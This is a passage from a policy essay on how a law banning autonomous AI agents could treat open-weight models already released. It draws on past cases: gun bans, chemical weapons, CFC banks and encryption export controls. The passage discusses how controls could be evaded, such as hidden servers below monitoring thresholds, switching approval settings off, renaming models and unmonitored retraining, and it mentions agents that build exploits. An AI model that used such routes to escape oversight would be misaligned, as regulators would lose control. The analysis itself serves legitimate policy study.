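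The treaty still worked. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances above the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. Most of the early improvement came from other banned chemicals, especially one that lasts only about five years in the air, so its existing stock disappeared by itself soon after production ended.

The exempt stock also made cheating harder to detect. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, although almost all production should have stopped by then. Scientists had to work out how much gas was leaking legally before they could identify the rise as probable illegal production. Another exemption covered CFCs and similar chemicals used to make other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of these would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery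 of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, report that industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

### Encryption software and gun files

Unlike guns and gases, software can be copied by its owners. Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

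Nobody knows how many copies existed, and the government never tried to recall them. The rules affected companies far more. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys but exported one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used spare time on his institute's computers to try enough of them to read a message from the export version, which took about eight days. The same method would have been hopeless against a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

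The government moved most encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted the main restrictions in 2000. The controls almost immediately failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who badly wanted it, but they did partly keep it out of most people's everyday software for a few years. They also left a lasting security flaw, as researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-strength keys because nobody had removed them.

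A takedown order also failed to remove existing plans for printed guns or stop new ones. In May 2013 a Texas group, Defense Distributed, published files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times and were sharing them elsewhere. Courts and state legislatures have argued over such files ever since. Other designers have published plans for much better guns. One of these, a semiautomatic carbine that appeared in 2020, needs no parts that European law regulates, and rebels in Myanmar have used it.

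Nobody has a good estimate of how much violence files for printing guns have caused. It is probably still much less than the violence people commit with ordinary guns, at least where ordinary guns are easy to get. A printed gun also needs ammunition, which a printer can't make.

### Which properties decided the outcomes?

Five properties explain most of the differences between these cases. Model weights need two rows, because a file for a data centre and a file for a laptop differ on some of them:

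| Stock | Could officials count it? | Does it wear out? | Does using it need scarce supplies? | Can owners copy it? | Did owners come forward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt US guns and magazines | Only roughly | Slowly | Ammunition, but shops sell it | No | The law did not ask them to |
| Guns in Australia and New Zealand | Only roughly | Slowly | Ammunition | No | Many did, for money |
| Declared chemical weapons | Yes | Over decades | Military equipment | No | Yes, as governments |
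| CFCs in old equipment | Only by calculation | Yes, at 2 to 20% a year | No | No | The treaty did not ask them to |
| Encryption software | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Printed-gun files | No | No | A printer and ammunition | Yes | No |
| Weights of large models | Not the files, but some of the servers | No | Yes, data-centre hardware | Yes | Large hosts probably would |
| Weights of small models | No | No | No | Yes | Few would |

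Copying matters most because it changes how to read every other column. Police who collect half of a country's banned rifles halve the stock, but if they delete half the copies of a model, people can replace them the same evening. Counting the copies also becomes pointless, because the total can change so much in a day.

Wear helped reduce existing stocks only for CFCs. A well-kept rifle can last for generations, and a file lasts as long as someone occasionally moves it to a new disk. But model weights lose value as better systems appear. The nearest parallel is chemical weapons, which the United States found easier to destroy when it no longer expected to use them. An owner may delete an old model for the same reason, though a criminal might keep it.

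Controlling scarce supplies gives a government the most leverage over the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs well over a terabyte of memory, so having the file without the server chips to run it is a little like having a rifle without bullets. Unlike bullets, though, server chips last for years, so cutting off new ones would take a long time to have much effect. The same servers can also run permitted assistants, so a government could not cut off forbidden agents without cutting off those assistants too, unless it had some way to see what the chips were doing.

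The last column depends on what owners stand to lose. A large hosting company has customers, offices and a licence to protect, so it would probably declare which models it runs and switch off any banned ones. Someone with Qwen3.8-27B on a home computer has little reason to declare it.

### Where harm adds up

These five properties don't fully explain why the Montreal Protocol counts as a success even though it left the banks alone. One reason is that damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas released. Each tonne does roughly as much harm as the next tonne of the same gas, so a treaty that prevents 90 percent of emissions prevents about 90 percent of the harm from them. By contrast, one hidden stock of chemical weapons can kill many people even if every other country has destroyed its own.

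Harm from AI agents could follow either pattern. Routine fraud adds up much as CFCs do, because ten fraudsters with agents will usually steal more than one would. A rule that removed agents from most hosts would reduce such fraud even if thousands of private copies survived. An attack on a power grid, or help with a biological weapon, would be more like the sarin in Syria. That risk depends on whether one capable group keeps a copy and a server to run it on, and hardly at all on the number of copies or the share of users who obey the law.

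The same tool-only rule could therefore succeed against fraud and fail against catastrophe, with exactly the same number of copies left in circulation.

### What the old policies would do to weights

Grandfathering would be easier to check for an exact file than for an ammunition magazine, because a magazine from 1993 looks much like one from 1995. A file has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and changing a single weight changes the hash. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company was running the GLM-5.2 that Z.ai released in June 2026, not a newer model. But many useful copies would not match because they have been quantised (compressed) or fine-tuned. If the law exempted those copies too, developers could do what Intratec did and sell a new product as a slightly altered old one. Otherwise, most people running compressed models at home would be breaking the law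 from the first day.

The American ban also shows how people can get around a law that depends on easily changed features. Removing a flash hider or a bayonet mount could make a banned rifle legal without changing how it fired. The setting that makes a harness require approval is even easier to change, and an owner can change it back after an inspection.

An exempt stock of models could hide illegal production, as the CFC banks did. Suppose a law let people go on using models released before 2027, and an agent broke into a hospital's network in 2029. Investigators would have to work out whether the agent ran on an old model with a better harness or a new one trained in secret. Atmospheric scientists could at least measure CFC-11 in the air and compare it with a calculation, but nobody can take such a measurement for agents on private servers.

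A buyback of weights makes no sense. When New Zealand paid around NZ$1,700 for a rifle, the owner no longer had it. Someone who sells the government a copy of Kimi K3 can keep another, then duplicate the file and sell it again. Buying hardware would be more sensible, because a server is a single object that the police can carry away. But it would be expensive, and the owner could use the money to rent another server abroad.

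Amnesties are more likely to work, because they cost little and appeal to people who want to stay within the law. New Zealand's amnesty worked alongside a deadline and the threat of prison. An amnesty for companies that ran agents before a ban could show who has large servers and which models run on them. It would do almost nothing about criminal groups, because coming forward would mean admitting to an offence that nobody had noticed.

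Attrition means ending the supply and waiting for the stock to run down. It worked well for CFCs in refrigerators, more slowly for those in foam, and very slowly for gun magazines in the United States. The number of copies of a model would fall only if people stopped recopying its files. Its use could fall much faster, as hosts moved to newer permitted systems and stopped paying for the memory that the old one takes up. This would not require confiscation, but the flow of new agents would have to stop. Imports of old magazines were enough to keep the American stock topped up, and a single country that kept publishing agents would add far more to the supply of models.

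People also react before a ban begins. Koper and colleagues warned that merely discussing a wider ban in Congress would probably raise production of the guns under discussion. A long public debate about banning agents could likewise increase the number of copies of their weights in private hands.

### Encryption is the closest guide

Of these cases, encryption is the most similar to model weights. Both are information that anyone can copy and that does not wear out, and both have many lawful users. The export controls suggest that under a tool-only law, copies would survive, people who badly wanted them would get them, and large companies would change their products to comply. Those changes could leave ordinary users with weaker protection than the people the law was aimed at, as with Netscape's browser.

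The comparison with PGP is too pessimistic in two respects. The strongest agents need hardware that few people own, so officials could look for the servers that run them. PGP ran on any personal computer of its day, which left officials with no such servers to find. A frozen model would also probably become less and less effective against defenders with newer systems, whereas a message properly encrypted with a long key in 1995 could be just as hard to read twenty years later.

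The comparison with encryption may be too optimistic in one respect. Strong encryption mostly protects people, so the failure of controls on it was tolerable, and the United States gave up its controls partly because they were hurting American companies and their customers. Agents protect people too, but the most capable released ones can also build working exploits, so a failure to control them might do much more harm.

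The other cases each match part of the problem. The large hosts resemble the governments that declared their chemical weapons, since they are few, visible and able to comply, but a hidden model, unlike a hidden nerve agent, doesn't run out with use. The CFC banks show that a ban on new production can achieve most of its purpose while the old stock remains, though that stock leaks away on its own and models do not. Printed-gun files, like model weights, need equipment before they can do harm, but a gun printer costs a few hundred dollars and a server for K3.1 Pro costs hundreds of thousands.

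## How could a tool-only law treat models already released?

Any new ban needs a transitional clause to settle what happens to things people already own. No government has written one for autonomous agents. The nearest examples are in the EU's AI Act and a draft treaty against superintelligence. American politicians have also considered several measures against Chinese models.

### Europe gives older models a deadline

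Under the AI Act, a developer that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for such models. These rules mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, risk management. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, this postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added prohibited practices. The 2027 deadline remains in the amended text of Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces.

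The 2027 deadline applies to few of the strongest agents. Kimi K2 qualifies for the grace period because it came out in July 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later and had none. The duty also falls on developers, so someone who only holds a copy has nothing to do by 2027. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company that modifies a model enough to count as its provider is responsible only for its own changes.

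Another paragraph of Article 111 would be more useful to someone drafting a tool-only law. Unless they are meant for use by public authorities, high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This exemption does not extend to Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, which covers both old and new systems. The Act does not prohibit autonomy as such. If European legislators added general autonomous agents to Article 5 without writing a new exemption, a company running GLM-5.3 as an agent would have to stop on the day the ban took effect.

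### The draft treaty lets people keep using old models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, addresses released models most directly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". They would let people keep running these models but cap any further training at 10^23 operations, to forbid only large modifications.

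They would enforce this through hardware. Anyone whose chips have more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. An eight-chip H200 server, which can run GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, falls below both limits, so a criminal group could keep one in a warehouse without having to declare it.

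The same limit restricts further training only loosely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, someone could break the rule by passing the 10^23 cap after 73 days on hardware that nobody monitors. Training takes several times as much memory as running a model, so these chips couldn't fully retrain a model as large as GLM-5.3, but they could retrain a smaller one.

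Scher and colleagues tolerated old models partly because, in August 2025, existing AI did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. If a model could automate much of AI development, or cause a catastrophe without further training, they think governments would have to control its use as well. That would take more invasive measures, because checking how people use an existing model is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one. They also want the treaty's technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much more capable. Better harnesses raise the same concern.

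Aguirre proposes no transitional rule for released models. His cap on how fast a model runs, 10^20 operations a second, would apply to old and new models, but he roughly equates that to about 100,000 H100s. He would impose strict liability on those who create or host dangerous systems, but not on end users. He is much tougher on new releases. He would give open-weight models no exemption from safety criteria, and would require highly capable, general and autonomous systems to have an off-switch that nobody can remove, which no developer can guarantee for a file on someone else's computer.

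Bengio and colleagues would also use their Scientist AI to check each action before an agent takes it, but a person with a private copy of GLM-5.3 could leave out this guardrail too. None of the three main uses they propose for Scientist AI deals with models already in circulation.

### American measures depend on who made the model

In November 2026 two House committees reported on an investigation they had begun in April (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. The committees expect models to be harder to remove because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. Their first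 recommendations are to build American alternatives and find out which models companies are running.

The Trump administration has been similarly cautious. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings in July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no blanket ban by mid-October. A month later, officials were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

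The Commerce Department has also considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which mainly restricts what American companies may sell to a listed firm. Z.ai is already on the list, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model.

Congress has considered a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Another bill, which followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A shutdown order could work against OpenAI's servers or a hosting company, but officials would have to find a private copy before they could enforce an order against it.

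Apart from that last bill, these measures depend on a model's country of origin. A company could satisfy them by replacing GLM-5.3 with Amazon's Ergo and running it with approvals off. Promoting American open models would also increase the number of released models that a later tool-only law would have to address.

### Four ways to treat the stock

A legislature could exempt released models and ban only new ones. It could let people keep the old models but forbid them to run one as an agent. It could forbid companies to host models above some level of capability, where hosting means selling access to a model or renting out a server to run it on. Or it could forbid possession altogether. These options have very different consequences for the same users:

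| User | Exempt the stock | Forbid running as an agent | Forbid hosting | Forbid possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with Qwen3.8-27B at home, approvals off | Legal | Illegal | Legal | Illegal |
| Cloud company selling access to GLM-5.3 | Legal | Legal if customers approve each step | Illegal | Illegal |
| Researcher studying GLM-5.3's weights on her own server | Legal | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
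| Security team running GLM-5.3 as an agent on its own server | Legal | Illegal | Legal | Illegal |

Exempting models already released would demand the least. Developers would stop publishing agents after a cut-off date, and everyone else could carry on. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro would remain in legal use without supervision. Much of the burden would fall on the victims of any attacks and on developers who rely on open releases to attract customers. MiniMax has announced M4 but not yet published its weights, so with a cut-off of 1 January 2027, whether M4 is exempt could depend on how quickly MiniMax finishes its safety tests.

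The purest tool-only rule would let people keep released models but ban running them as agents, so a person would have to approve each step. Large companies would probably comply, since an auditor could ask for the approval logs and any employee could report a team that had switched approvals off. People running models at home could break the rule without anyone else knowing. The rule would slow down everyone who obeyed it, and it would hurt security teams the most because attackers would not slow down.

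Even people who obeyed the rule might not supervise much. Aguirre worries about a person's role shrinking to clicking "yes, go ahead". Someone who approves commands without reading them has still followed the rule.

A ban on hosting would let the government deal mainly with companies it can find. It would require a reliable test of capability, though, and Japan's AI Safety Institute at first scored GLM-5.3 at less than a tenth of its real ability to build exploits. The ban would also go further than a tool-only rule needs to, because a host cannot see whether customers approve each step and would have to withdraw GLM-5.3 even from people who only want an assistant. Small firms would lose access, while firms that could afford a server and criminals who had one would keep it.

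Forbidding possession would require websites to remove the files and everyone to delete their copies. Police could fully enforce the ban only by searching private computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think such monitoring would be morally undesirable. Some businesses would break the law unknowingly because they had bought a product with a renamed Qwen model inside. Others would spend months replacing models they had built into their services. Most of the remaining copies would belong to people willing to break the law.

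### The case for leaving open models alone

Many people would oppose even the mildest of the four treatments. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Nathan Lambert launched in 2025, argues that much AI research depends on open models, and that American researchers and companies will build on Chinese ones if they have no good American ones. Researchers can retrain an open-weight model, examine its internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on the same weights. With a closed model, they can do only what the developer allows, and the developer may retire it before they finish.

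Open weights also let companies compete to host the same model, which keeps prices down. Mark Zuckerberg hopes open weights will keep a handful of companies from controlling powerful AI, but Aguirre doubts it. He points out that free operating systems have existed for decades, and Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. He would rather have publicly owned AI and non-profit developers. His comparison is a fair warning about market share, but it leaves out the benefits of a free alternative to its users.

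A hospital that runs its own model does not have to send patient records to anyone. But to check that the hospital approves each of the model's steps, inspectors might have to read logs that contain those records.

The defence argument is the hardest for supporters of a tool-only law to answer. Joshua Saxe's case for open releases depends on defenders using agents at scale, which the law would forbid. The other benefits of open models mostly require access to the weights, and people could keep those benefits while approving each step a model takes. A researcher can study a model without letting it act alone, and an exemption for isolated test computers would cover most experiments that do need an agent. The case for open models is therefore very strong against a ban on possession, but it rests mainly on defence and lost productivity if the ban covers only running them as agents.

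Someone can accept all these benefits for the models already released and still think the next ones will be too dangerous to publish. A law that exempts existing models would suit that view.

### The argument that it is already too late

Some people might support a tool-only law in principle but think governments have missed their chance. Their argument goes like this:

1. Copies of the released models will survive any ban.
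2. People can run them without anyone noticing.
3. They are dangerous enough to defeat the purpose of a tool-only regime.
4. Therefore, a tool-only regime would fail.

Copies of popular models would almost certainly survive, and neither Scher and colleagues nor Aguirre relies on destroying them. Their survival arguably matters less than how many people run them, on what hardware and for what purpose.

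Whether people could run the models unseen depends on the models' size. Even at 4 bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro slightly exceeds the draft treaty's memory limit, so anyone running it would have to declare the hardware or compress the model further. GLM-5.3, the model with the strongest evidence of dangerous ability, fits well below the limit, so monitoring hardware would work poorly for it. Monitoring could become more effective over time. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a group with a hidden server would eventually have to replace it, and governments that tracked every sale might notice.

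The third premise is the most disputed because it depends on the regime's purpose. If that purpose is to stop cyberattacks by unsupervised agents, the premise looks fairly strong. GLM-5.3 can build working exploits. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites public reports that the attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That case is more serious than the one involving the lone hacker in July.

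But Aguirre, Bengio and Scher mainly fear superhuman agents that people could not control. A law meant to prevent those can allow weaker ones, just as a nuclear weapons treaty can allow conventional bombs. No released model is close to being able to take control from humanity, and criminal use of GLM-5.3 is a problem for police and security teams. Aguirre thought in 2025 that tools about as powerful as the best systems of the day were probably manageable. GLM-5.3 is considerably stronger, so his judgement may not apply to it, but an agent can still be harmful without being uncontrollable.

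The comparison with bombs fails in one respect, because a conventional bomb cannot help to design a nuclear one. Released agents can write code, run experiments and, as GLM-5.3's score on PostTrainBench suggests, train other models. If agents like GLM-5.3 can do much of the work of AI research, a hidden group could use the exempt models to help build what the law was meant to prevent. In that situation, Scher and colleagues say, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

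The reply is that research also takes computing power, which governments can restrict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous new agent takes *C* operations to train today, a hidden group can manage *L*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year. The group has to wait

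*t* = log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*)

years before it can start. Sixteen H100s can perform about 10^24 operations in two years. If the agent takes 10^26 today, the wait is 4.2 years at the historical rate. If released agents doubled the pace of research, so that *g* was 9, it would be 2.1 years. If a ban on research halved the pace, it would be 8.4 years.

Nobody knows the right value of *C* for a superhuman agent, and a group with more hidden chips could start sooner. The historical rate also came from thousands of researchers, many of whom had large data centres for their experiments. A limit on chips would slow agents down a great deal if they need experiments on that scale to find better methods, but not if reasoning and small tests are enough, in which case the counter-reply succeeds. PostTrainBench does not settle this, because it involves training a model by known methods, which is much easier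 than inventing new ones.

Someone who accepts all three premises could still reject the conclusion, because the premises concern only models already released, and a tool-only law would also stop new releases of agentic models. Even if the law could not recall GLM-5.3, it might still prevent another jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. This reply gets weaker the longer governments wait, because they cannot recall the models released in the meantime.
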